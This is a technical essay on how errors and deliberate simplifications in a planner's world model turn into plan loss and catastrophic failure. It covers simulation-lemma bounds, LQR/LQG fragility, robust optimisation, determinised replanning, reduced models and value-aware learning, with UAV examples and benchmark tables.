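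On 33 standard data sets of recorded behaviour, mostly from simulated robots, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and beat the best previous results on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. These results are consistent with the simulation lemma, in which a smaller δ allows a longer horizon. Stopping a rollout where the models disagree keeps it in regions where δ is likely to be small, unless the models all make the same mistake.

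### Where the errors lie

The simulation lemma uses the largest model error anywhere, even in states that no sensible plan would visit. In the windy grid described earlier, the model without wind misplaces about 22% of the probability in a cell with four free neighbours. The bound is the same whether or not there are danger zones, although the wind does little harm without them.

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula that accounts for where the model's errors occur. The difference between a plan's realised and promised values is the sum of the model's one-step errors, averaged over the states and actions the plan visits. The formula weights each transition error by how much it changes the predicted value of the next state. Suppose δ is 0.005 where a UAV spends 10% of its time and zero elsewhere, and the predicted values of states differ by at most 10 points.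 With γ = 0.99, the gap is then at most about 0.5 points, a hundredth of the classical bound of 49.5.

Finding the largest error is also impractical, because it would mean testing every action in every state. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that instead uses the average error on recorded data, which is easier to measure. This version adds a second term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies. With γ = 0.99, a divergence of only 0.0001 makes that term 283 points, though only 100 are possible, so the guarantee covers only policies that are almost the same as the old one.

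Another weakness of total variation distance is that it ignores how far apart two states are. If a deterministic model places a UAV one centimetre from its true position, it has put all the probability on the wrong state and δ is 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound for deterministic systems that measures errors as distances. The bound depends on a growth factor, which is the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby trajectories can grow in one step, including the policy's reaction. It holds only if γ times this growth factor is less than 1. When the growth factor is 1, the effective horizon enters the bound squared, as before. With γ = 0.99, lowering the growth factor to 0.9 reduces the part of the bound due to wrong dynamics by about 90%, because old errors fade. The bound does not apply to systems in which errors grow much faster, such as an aircraft that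 loses stability.

Errors from limited data also partly cancel, whereas the lemma allows every error to push toward the worst outcome. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* shows the effect for a planner that can sample any state and action in a simulator. A crude analysis implies that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon. A sharper analysis uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its full range and reduces this to the third power, so going from 10 steps to 100 requires 1,000 times as much data instead of 10,000. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

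### Whether the errors change the choice

As in the earlier headwind example, an error that doesn't change the planner's choice causes no plan loss. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the choice stays correct if the best option leads the second-best by more than twice the largest value error. The same condition works for predicted values, which the planner can see. If every prediction is within 0.5 points of the truth, a plan with a predicted lead of more than 1 point is the best.

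The loss depends on more than the size of the transition error. Zhu and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions, while a model with a total variation error of 1 can still predict the value of every policy correctly. The second case occurs, for example, when a model always predicts the wrong one of two equally good landing sites. Reversing a near tie usually causes little loss, since the loss is at most twice the error in the predicted values.

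Records of past missions may not show how much of a loss came from model error. Zhu and colleagues split the loss into the part that the same planner would have suffered with a perfect model and the part due to model error. They construct a family of true systems in which the planner's actions produce identical records, but the first part ranges from none of the loss to all of it. More missions with the same plan cannot separate the two parts, because the systems differ in the results of actions that the planner never tried.

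Their remedy is to compare each proposed plan with a reference plan and switch to it only if the predicted improvement exceeds a bound on the model's error in that comparison. Otherwise, the planner gathers more evidence about the model. They tested a version of this rule on three benchmarks in which a language model must choose and fill in software commands. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 63% without a world model, 51% when the agent always followed the world model, and 92% with the rule. The next-best method reached 80%. The paper is under review. Mistakes in these tasks also do not build up over hundreds of steps, as they can in a flight.

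## When does a small model error cause a catastrophic failure?

The bounds on plan loss describe the worst case for a given model error, and most systems lose much less. If a UAV burns 1% more fuel than its model predicts, the error may have no effect, lower the mission score slightly, or lead to the loss of the aircraft. The outcome depends on whether a failure can be undone, whether results change abruptly at a threshold, and whether feedback amplifies the error.

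### Failures that cannot be undone

Suppose a model of a UAV's 100-step mission omits a 1% chance of a mishap at each step. If each mishap wastes one step, the UAV loses about 1% of the mission on average. If a mishap destroys the UAV, its chance of completing all 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A mission that earns points only on completion then loses about 63% of its expected value. A mission that earns the same amount at every step loses only about 37%, because a UAV that crashes late has already earned most of its points.

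*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains that recoverable losses add up across steps, while the chances of surviving an irreversible failure at each step multiply. A small average loss per step is therefore good enough when losses are recoverable, but not always when failures are irreversible. Suppose a UAV learns from experience, so that its risk of crashing at step t is 1/t from step 2 onward. Its average risk per step tends to zero, but so does its chance of surviving T steps, which is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (T−1)/T = 1/T. If the risk is 1/t² instead, the UAV has a 50% chance of never crashing.

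Plaut and colleagues point out that most guarantees for learning algorithms assume every mistake is recoverable. An agent cannot learn that an action is fatal by trying it. They therefore let the agent ask a mentor what to do. In the worst case, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards.

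*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, defines a dead end as a state from which even the best policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. Standard models for reaching a goal at the lowest cost assume no such states exist.

A dead end can look harmless when the agent can still act but nothing it does will lead to the goal. *SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) calls these implicit dead ends. For example, a UAV that has flown too far to return on its remaining fuel may fly normally for another hour, even though its mission has already failed.

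The effect of a small error also depends on the penalty for reaching a dead end. If the penalty is D points, an error of δ in the probability of reaching a dead end changes a plan's value by δD. In the earlier fuel simulations, where the penalty for a failed mission was 800 points, each percentage point of unpredicted risk reduced a plan's value by 8 points.

For some missions, such as an expedition with people's lives at stake, the planner may treat the penalty for failure as infinite. If every plan carries some risk of failure, every plan then has infinite expected cost, so the planner can't use expected cost to rank them. Kolobov and colleagues instead choose the plan most likely to reach the goal, and consider cost only to break ties. This rule is also sensitive to small errors, because overstating one route's risk by 0.1 percentage points can make the planner choose another that costs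 ten times as much.

### Errors that feedback amplifies

A UAV that holds its position against the wind makes many small corrections, and an error in one correction affects those that follow. In the simplest model, a single number x gives the distance from the desired position:

x′ = ax + bu + w

Here x′ is the distance one step later, u is the control input, and w is random noise with variance 1. If the planner uses the rule u = kx, then x′ = (a + bk)x + w. The closed-loop factor, c = a + bk, is the share of a deviation that remains after one step. The variance V of x settles at the value that satisfies V = c²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − c²).

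| True closed-loop factor | Variance of the position |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |
| 1 or more | grows without limit |

If the planner's model predicts a factor of 0.5 and the true factor is 0.6, the variance is 17% higher than predicted. If the model predicts 0.9 and the true factor is 1.0, the error is the same size, but the variance grows without limit.

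In linear quadratic control, the planner chooses k to minimise the average of qx² + ru², where q and r are the prices of deviation and control effort. With several state variables and controls, matrices A, B and K take the place of a, b and k. Control theorists use the name certainty equivalence for the method that produces the nominal plan, which is to estimate A and B and then treat the estimates as exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if neither estimate is wrong by more than ε, and ε is small enough,

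J(K̂) − J(K*) ≤ Cε²

J is the average cost in the true system, K̂ is the nominal rule, K* is the best rule, and C is a constant that depends on the system. Halving the model error divides the bound on the loss by four.

The proof first shows that an error of ε in the model changes the control rule by an amount at most proportional to ε. It then uses an exact formula for the cost of a wrong rule. With one state variable and noise of variance 1, the formula is

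J(k) − J(k*) = (r + b²p)(k − k*)² / (1 − c²)

where px² is the part of the future cost that depends on the starting position x when the planner uses the best rule. The loss depends on the square of k − k* because k* is at the bottom of a smooth cost curve, where the slope is zero.

Suppose a, b, q and r are all 1. The best rule is k = −0.618, with an average cost of 1.618. If the model sets a to 0.95, the loss is 0.33% of that cost. The loss rises to 1.3% at 0.9 and 5.5% at 0.8, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

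The formula also shows why the error has to be small enough. The factor c in the denominator is the true closed-loop factor under the wrong rule, and the loss tends to infinity as c approaches 1. No single limit on ε can work for every system. Mania and colleagues give an example where a = 1 and the control has only a tiny effect b. A model error of size b can make this effect zero in the model, and then no rule stabilises the modelled system.

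Published conditions on the error can be very strict. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves a squared-error bound for parameter errors of at most 1/(256‖P‖⁵), where P is the matrix version of p and ‖P‖ is its size. This limit is about 0.0001 when ‖P‖ is 2 and about 0.00000004 when ‖P‖ is 10. Systems that are hard to control have a large P, so their limit is very small. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the numerical example above, the limit would be about 0.0004, but an error of 0.2 did little harm.

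Mania and colleagues compare the nominal rule with an earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues. The nominal rule has the better guarantee when the model is accurate, because its loss bound is proportional to ε² and the robust controller's is proportional to ε. But the robust controller's bound holds for larger errors, so that controller is safer when the model is only moderately accurate.

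### Doyle's counterexample

So far the planner has known the state exactly. In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control it has only noisy measurements, so it estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines them with the model's predictions. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), using the estimate in the usual control rule is optimal.

Engineers measure a controller's robustness by its stability margin. One kind, the gain margin, is how far the true strength of the control can depart from the assumed strength before the system becomes unstable. In continuous time, a linear quadratic controller that measures every state is guaranteed to remain stable if the control is more than half as strong as assumed, with no upper limit. John Doyle proved in 1978 that linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controllers have no such guarantee.

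His example has two state variables, whose rates of change are

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

The noise w has intensity σ and affects both variables. A sensor measures x₁ with noise of intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² on the assumption that the control strength m is exactly 1. Without control, both variables grow without limit.

The optimal control is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the filter's estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

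1 + (1 − m)fd > 0 and f + d − 4 + 2(m − 1)fd > 0

In both conditions, the product fd multiplies the error in m. The first requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(fd), and the second puts a lower limit on m. As q and σ increase, f and d grow and both limits approach 1. With q = σ = 1, the system is stable only for m between about 0.92 and 1.06. With q = σ = 10,000, the system becomes unstable if the control is 0.01% stronger than assumed.

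If the controller could measure both state variables, the same control rule would be stable for every m above 2/f, which is never more than 0.5. The fragility therefore comes from relying on the filter, which calculates the effect of every control input as if m were 1.

Doyle's result is compatible with the theorem of Mania and colleagues, which also covers LQG control, although in discrete time. They show that for a particular system and design, the loss grows only with the square of the model error if the error is below some threshold. That threshold shrinks toward zero as q and σ increase, so Doyle can find, for any error however small, a design that the error makes unstable.

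Mania and colleagues make the same point about their own result. Their limit on ε in the LQG case includes a factor of 1/Γ¹¹, where Γ is 1 plus the size of the largest of several matrices, including the controller and filter gains. If Γ is 10, this factor alone is 10⁻¹¹.

Not every LQG controller is as fragile as the one in Doyle's example. In that example, the designer can instead assume that the noise enters only through x₂ and is very strong. The filter is then less accurate under the original noise, but the controller regains nearly all of the margin it would have if both variables were measured.

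### Plans at the edge of a limit

Suppose a UAV carries 100 units of fuel and the best route in the model uses exactly 100. If the true burn rate is 1% higher, the route needs 101 units and the UAV comes down just short of its base. With no reserve, the UAV runs out of fuel half the time if the estimated burn rate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whether the typical error is 10% or 0.01%. If the errors are normally distributed, a reserve of two standard deviations cuts the failure rate to 2.3%, and a more accurate model makes that reserve smaller.

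Reserves have no value in the nominal model, so optimisation pushes plans toward their limits on fuel, time and distance. In a linear program, where the score and all the limits are linear, a best plan can normally be found at a corner of the set of allowed plans, where several limits hold exactly. If a plan sits exactly at five limits, each with an independent 50% chance of being violated, it fails 97% of the time.

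In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) tested how fragile optimal solutions were on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. They solved each problem, then randomly changed the coefficients that were likely to be uncertain by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its required value.

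In one problem, PILOT4, a constraint requires a sum of terms to be at least 23.4. In the best solution, one term is about 104,958 and the others add up to about −104,935, so the sum only just meets the requirement and even a tiny error can violate it. The violation can be large because the big terms almost cancel. If all the uncertain coefficients are wrong by 0.1% in the worst direction (the paper misprints this as 0.01%), the sum falls by about 105, or 450% of the required value.

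Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found the same weakness in the design of a 40-ring antenna. The design sets a weight for each ring so that the signal is close to 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. In the best design, the unwanted signal was at most 0.018. They then changed every weight at random by up to 0.1%, to represent small manufacturing errors, and the peak unwanted signal ranged from 97 to 536 over 100 trials. For 0.1% errors to have this effect, the absolute values of the rings' contributions must add up to more than 500,000, and the contributions must almost completely cancel in the intended design.

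The damage also depends on what the limit represents. A delivery that arrives a minute late may cost a small fee, but violating a physical constraint can make a structure collapse or explode, as *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998) notes. When an aircraft runs out of fuel in flight, it crosses a threshold and the failure is irreversible.

Even without a catastrophe, limits can stop the loss from growing with the square of the error. *Coordinated Mean-Field Control for Systemic Risk* (2025) derives a squared-error bound for a class of control problems, provided the best control stays away from the points where it would switch. At a limit, the cost curve may still be sloping, so a small change in the plan can change the cost proportionally. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) allows for limits on the control inputs, and its performance bound includes a term proportional to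 the error as well as a squared term. Limits on inputs are fairly harmless because the planner can always obey them. A limit on the fuel left at landing is more dangerous because whether the UAV meets it depends on the true system.

### How to recognise the danger in advance

A planner can check for irreversible failures by testing whether the agent could get back from each state the plan might reach. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy can lead from any state to any other. In an ergodic MDP, an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) finds recoverable states by working backward from a set of known safe states. It adds the states from which the agent can return to this set in one step, then in two, and so on until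 it finds no more.

The check depends on the model, and Moldovan and Abbeel show that a planner's best estimate of the transition probabilities isn't enough. Suppose the only way out of a valley is through a gap that is either always clear or always blocked, with equal probability. A UAV in the valley has a 50% chance of being trapped, however often it tries to leave. But a model that averages the two cases treats each attempt as having a separate 50% chance of success, so the UAV seems almost certain to escape within ten tries.

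A UAV can also fail to return even when every possible model contains a way back. If the way back is to the left in one model and to the right in another, a UAV that cannot tell which model is correct may go the wrong way. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that succeeds with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the possible models. Deciding whether any plan meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They use a stricter condition that is easier to compute but may reject some safe plans.

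To check for thresholds, the planner can list the constraints that the plan barely satisfies and compare each margin with the likely model error. It can also repeat Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's test, which needs no new data, by changing the uncertain numbers slightly and checking whether the plan still satisfies every constraint. Large terms that nearly cancel are another warning sign.

For feedback, the main warning signs are a closed-loop factor close to 1 and large controller or filter gains. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) gives an explicit guaranteed tolerance for model error. It depends on a bound on how fast deviations fade, and it shrinks at least in proportion to the distance between that bound and 1. Other things being equal, moving the bound from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore cut the tolerance by a factor of ten or more. Because LQG control has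 no general margin, Doyle advised designers to test each design, for example by varying the assumed control strength.

A planner can also treat its own model as the true system, plan with a slightly altered copy, then double the alteration and repeat the test. If the loss rises about fourfold, it probably grows with the square of the error in this range. A twofold rise suggests a limit is affecting the plan, and a sudden jump means a threshold or instability is close.

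These tests can miss a structural error. In an example from *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), two numbers describe how the control acts on the system, but the learner estimates only one and fixes the other at a wrong value. With enough data, its estimate of the first number becomes correct on average, yet the extra cost can be arbitrarily large. A test that varies only the estimated number would not check the fixed one, so the planner also needs to vary the numbers its model treats as fixed.

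## Which simplifications can a planner afford?

A simplified model contains errors that the designer chose, and they can do as much harm as accidental ones. But the designer often has a more detailed model that is too large to solve and can still be used to test a finished plan, since testing a plan takes much less computation than searching for the best one. The main ways to shrink a model are to keep one outcome per action, keep a few outcomes, merge similar states, or predict only what affects the decision.

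### Keeping one outcome per action

Determinisation replaces uncertain actions with certain ones. If a UAV reaches its target in 80% of attempts, it always does in the simplified model. The planner then needs only a sequence of actions that ends at the goal, instead of a policy covering every state that chance might produce. Fast programs exist for finding such a sequence. When something unexpected happens, the planner replans from the new state.

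*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the simple program that won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where most of the other entries solved MDPs. The program converts the problem to a deterministic one and passes it to FF, a fast deterministic planner. It follows FF's plan until it reaches a state that the plan did not predict, then calls FF again from that state.

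The 2004 version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action. If an action has a 10% chance of a lucky result, this version includes an action that always produces that result. The table shows how often each version reached the goal in 30 trials on five of the 2004 problems.

| Problem | Most likely outcome only | Every outcome as an action |
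|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld with 8 blocks | 30 | 30 |
| Air travel | 0 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky moves | 0 | 11 |
| Tireworld | 7 | 7 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 |

In Blocksworld, the agent stacks blocks and sometimes drops one. It can pick the block up again, so ignoring the drops does little harm. In the air travel problem, each attempt at a step is very unlikely to succeed. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so a model with only that outcome contains no way to reach the goal. The other three problems have dead ends. The first version usually omits them, while the second includes them but lets the planner choose the good outcome every time.

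In Tireworld, a planner that ignores flat tyres chooses a route that usually fails. A car has a 15% chance of a flat on each drive between towns, and without a spare it is stuck. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) compares two plans. The shortest route, which this planner chooses, takes nine drives and passes no spares, so its chance of success is about 0.85⁹, or 23%.

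The better plan detours to collect spares. The car reaches the first spare after three drives, with probability 0.85³ = 61%. It then has three stretches of four drives, each ending at another spare, and it can survive one flat on each stretch. The chance of at most one flat in four drives is 0.85⁴ + 4 × 0.85³ × 0.15 = 89%. The last two drives are safe because the car still has a spare. The plan's chance of success is therefore 0.61 × 0.89³ = 43%, and skipping unnecessary detours raises it to just over 57%. In the competition, FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, which matches the 23% for the short route. The planner mGPT, which used the probabilities, succeeded in 16.

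Yoon and colleagues also ran the second version on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered. It succeeded more often than the official winner in eight of nine domains. They attribute such results partly to the problems, most of which did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Even without dead ends, replanning can waste actions. On the 2006 Blocksworld problems, the replanner succeeded in 86% of trials and averaged 73 actions in those successful trials. FOALP, which solved the problem as an MDP, succeeded in every trial and averaged 37 actions.

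### Problems that defeat replanning

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems lose essential information when a planner makes them deterministic. According to treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, they require three conditions:

- The agent can reach the goal by more than one route.
- Where the routes separate, the agent's choice of action affects which one it takes.
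- One action makes a dead end more likely than another does, although both leave some chance of reaching the goal.

The last part of the third condition matters because even a deterministic model can rule out an action that leaves no chance of success. The conditions concern the probability of reaching the goal, so replanning can still waste time or fuel on a problem that doesn't meet them.

Their simplest example is about a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action instead of two, but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The table compares three deterministic versions of the problem.

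| Deterministic model | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of calling for help | Chance that the chosen plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only, 1 per action | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| Every outcome as an action, 1 per action | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| Every outcome as an action, cost −ln(probability) | 0.51 | 0 | 100% |

Replanning cannot help here because a fall kills the person. The third version works because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total is the one most likely to happen exactly as planned. But the planner still considers only one path at a time. Suppose one action always reaches the goal, by one of two equally likely paths. Another reaches it by a single path with a 60% chance, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Each path of the first action has a total of 0.69 and the successful path of the second has a total of 0.51, so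 the planner chooses the action that fails 40% of the time.

Policy rollout is a more reliable remedy. The planner tries each available action in a simulator that includes the probabilities, uses FF-Replan to choose the later actions, and averages the results over many runs. On the roof, about 60% of simulated climbs and all simulated calls for help succeed. Yoon and colleagues found that a prototype clearly improved on FF-Replan in the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld.

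They also suggest hindsight optimisation, which draws the random outcomes in advance, finds a plan for each draw, and takes the most common first action. This would not save the person on the roof, because each plan is made with the outcome already known, and the person has to act without knowing it. The climb succeeds in 60% of the draws and is the shortest plan in those, so climbing is the most common first action.

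### Keeping a few outcomes

A reduced model keeps only some of the possible outcomes of each action and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. If an action has outcomes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, dropping the last one changes the others to 0.78 and 0.22. The number of event sequences this removes grows quickly with the length of the plan. Ten actions can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences if each has three outcomes, but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each has two.

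The danger of leaving an outcome out of a model depends on where that outcome takes the agent. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, give the example of a robot on a pavement beside a road. It has a 10% chance of sliding into the road at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. A model without sliding gives the robot no safety reason to slow down. If it slides, it has no plan for being in the road and has to stop there to compute one.

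Their remedy is a portfolio of reduced models, which uses different amounts of detail in different states. The version they tested keeps every outcome in states from which the agent is likely to reach a risky state, and only the most likely outcome in other states. The model needs the extra detail in the states before the risky one, while the agent can still avoid it or prepare for it.

A user first describes the features of states where replanning would be unsafe. The program then takes random walks through the problem to create small sample problems, solves them, and estimates the probability that the agent reaches a risky state. It uses the full model wherever this probability is at least 25%. The threshold matters in the pavement example, where a single fast move has a 10% chance of ending in the road, which is below the threshold, while three fast moves have a 27% chance.

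Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method in 2019 on three kinds of problem:

- In the charging problems, an electric car buys and sells electricity while parked, and its owner may leave early. A state is risky if the car can no longer reach the required charge in time. The data came from 25 representative charging sessions on a university campus, with four different reward functions.
- In the six racetrack problems, a car has a 10% chance of slipping and a 20% chance that its acceleration changes at random. Risky states include those next to walls and potholes.
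- In the six sailing problems, the wind changes direction at random. Sailing against the wind or away from the goal counts as risky.

They compared the mixed model with one that kept only the most likely outcome everywhere and another that kept two outcomes everywhere. The table gives average results for each kind of problem. Extra cost is relative to the best plan in the full model, and time saved is relative to the time needed to solve that model.

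| Problem | Measure | One outcome | Two outcomes | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Replans in risky states | 16.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| | Extra cost | 34% | 35% | 8% |
| | Time saved | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Racetrack | Replans in risky states | 23.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| | Extra cost | 33% | 17% | 7% |
| | Time saved | 99% | 80% | 97% |
| Sailing | Replans in risky states | 38.0 | 20.4 | 4.1 |
| | Extra cost | 68% | 34% | 4% |
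| | Time saved | 91% | 67% | 86% |

The mixed model gave better plans than the two-outcome model and saved more time, so the placement of the detail mattered more than the amount. In the charging problems, including a second outcome everywhere did not lower the cost. But the mixed model did worse on one of the racetracks, where the planner replanned in risky states 17.0 times on average, compared with 11.6 times with the two-outcome model.

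These problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the simulations used the full model as the true system. The results therefore measure only the harm from dropping known outcomes. The method also depends on the user's list of risky features. "Risky" was a loose term in the sailing problems, where moving away from the goal is inefficient but not dangerous.

### Merging states

A planner can also treat several similar states as one. If this halves the number of states per UAV, it divides the number of joint states by 8 for three UAVs and by 16 for four.

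Merging states loses nothing if, for every action, all the states in a group have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group. The planner can then predict expected rewards from the group alone. For example, it can ignore the colour of a UAV's last target if the colour affects neither later rewards nor later movements.

Fuel usually fails this test. Suppose a UAV's tank holds up to 10 units, each step burns one, and the model has only two levels, "high" for 5 to 10 units and "low" for 0 to 4. Fuel drops from high to low only when a step starts with exactly 5 units. If the designer treats the six high levels as equally likely, the model gives each step that starts high a 1/6 chance of ending low, so it predicts a (5/6)¹⁰ = 16% chance that a full tank is still high after ten steps. In reality, a full tank is low after six steps and empty after ten.

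The merged model is wrong because the next state depends on more than the current one. A UAV that has just burned five units is closer to low than one that has just taken off, but both are in the same merged state. The simulation lemma bounds the error when the states in each group differ only slightly in their rewards and group transitions. It doesn't help here, because the model gives a UAV with 5 units a 1/6 chance of an event that is certain.

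A cautious designer might count every group as its lowest level. The plan then never relies on fuel that the UAV does not have, but it can leave most of the fuel unused. In the example, a full tank counts as 5 units, one step reduces it to 4, and the model counts 4 as 0, so the planner would allow only one step of flight. Narrower groups reduce the waste but save less computation.

### Predicting only what affects the decision

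A model learned from data has limited capacity, so learning one feature accurately can leave too little capacity for another. Ordinary training does not account for how the planner will use the model. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car deciding whether to stop at a red light, which does not need to predict how the leaves on the trees will move.

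Ordinary training chooses the model P̂ that minimises the average over the recorded states and actions of

Σ P(s′|s,a) ln[P(s′|s,a) / P̂(s′|s,a)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted next states, and minimising it is equivalent to making the recorded data as probable as possible. Value-aware model learning instead looks for a model that gives the planner the same values as the true system. For a value function V, a suitable objective is the average of

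( Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′) )²

Both sums run over all next states s′. The second pair of brackets contains the error in the predicted value of the next state, which also produces the transition term in the simulation lemma. Misplacing probability between two equally valuable states adds nothing to this error.

Suppose a drone's model can track only one feature, which it then predicts perfectly. The trees are equally likely to be in any of 16 positions, and a gate is equally likely to be open or closed. Ignoring the trees adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the ordinary error, while ignoring the gate adds ln 2 = 0.69. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that tracks the trees and gives the gate a 50% chance of being open. If an open gate is worth 10 points and a closed one nothing, this model always predicts 5 points, which is wrong by 5 either way. Value-aware training produces a model that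 tracks the gate and predicts every value correctly.

With unlimited capacity and data, both methods can find the true model, so the advantage comes from limited capacity. But training the model requires V, which the planner needs the model to calculate. One version of the method trains against a family of possible value functions, and another uses the planner's estimates as it works. If those estimates are wrong, the model may learn the wrong features. A change of task can also make the model useless. For example, if the drone that tracks only the gate must next inspect the trees, its model will have no information about them.

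Abachi and colleagues developed a version for planners that improve a policy in small steps. Such a planner needs only the direction of change that would raise the policy's value fastest, so they train the model to get that direction right. In their 2020 tests on a problem with finitely many states, this worked better than ordinary training when the model had limited capacity.

Ordinary training can even make a planner choose the worse option every time. *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a preprint from October 2026, gives an example with two options, where each test produces one success or failure that counts and ten irrelevant yes-or-no results. The first option succeeds 80% of the time, and its irrelevant results are "yes" 10% of the time. For the second option, these rates are 30% and 90%. The model has only one number per option to describe all 11 results. The best fit is (0.8 + 10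 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for the first option and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for the second, so the planner picks the second and loses 0.5 points on average. If the same model had been fitted only to the successes and failures, the planner would have picked the first option.

### World reward models

The preprint proposes replacing the simulation with a world reward model, which takes the task and the candidate plans and predicts which plan will do best, or how well each will do. The model learns from the results of executed plans.

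A theorem in the preprint explains why this could work. A simulation uses only information the planner already has, so it provides no new evidence about which plan is better and can't beat the best possible direct predictor with the same information. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular trained network will beat a particular simulator, so the preprint reports experiments that test this.

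The experiments used AI agents that write machine-learning programs and normally run each candidate to measure its performance, which can take hours. The direct predictor, ForeCritic, is a language model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. On 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training. When neither program had appeared in its training data, its accuracy was 71.5%. General-purpose language models scored between 53% and 62%, although some of those results came from different sets of pairs.

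The next experiment used ForeCritic in three agents. In AIDE and ML-Master it replaced the test runs during the search, and in ForeAgent it replaced a language model that compared programs. The table also includes Jev, another fast predictor, which was right on only 56% of the pairs.

| Agent | Original score | Score with Jev | Score with ForeCritic | Original time | Time with ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
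| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 3,164 s | 725 s |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 3,711 s | 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 4,111 s | 884 s |

The time savings are large, but the scores are weak evidence. They average one run on each of ten tasks, which use different scales. On three of the tasks, a lower score is better, so a higher average does not necessarily mean better programs.

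A value error of at most ε leaves the choice unchanged if the best option leads the second-best by more than 2ε. The preprint uses this condition to compare simulation with direct prediction, with scores between 0 and 1. If a simulation has H stages, misplaces at most δ of the probability at each stage, and scores the final result with an error of at most η, its value error is at most Hδ + η. With 20 stages, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.02, this limit is 0.22, so only a lead of more than 0.44 guarantees the right choice. For a direct predictor with a maximum error of 0.05, a lead of more than 0.10 is enough.

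Predicting the winner is also different from predicting the value. Suppose one plan always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 51% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second plan wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. ForeCritic learned from wins alone, so its training did not distinguish narrow losses from disastrous ones. For a UAV, a model that predicts values would be safer. It would still need results from many real or simulated flights, and it could only compare the plans it was given, whereas a simulator can also help the planner build new ones.

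### Testing a simplification

A designer who has a full model, even one too large to solve, can test a simplification in four steps:

1. List what the simple model omits and where each omission could leave the agent. Restore the detail if it could lead to a dead end, or to a place where stopping to replan is unsafe, and another action would make that less likely.
2. Make small versions of the task that the full model can solve. Plan with both models, run both plans in the full model, and measure the plan loss.
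3. Run the simple model's plan for the real task many times in the full model and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 runs without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time.
4. At the most important decisions, simulate the alternatives as well, because the third step can reveal an expectation gap but not a plan loss.

The acceptable loss depends on the task and on how much computing time the simplification saves. The test also treats the full model as correct, so it cannot detect an error that both models share.

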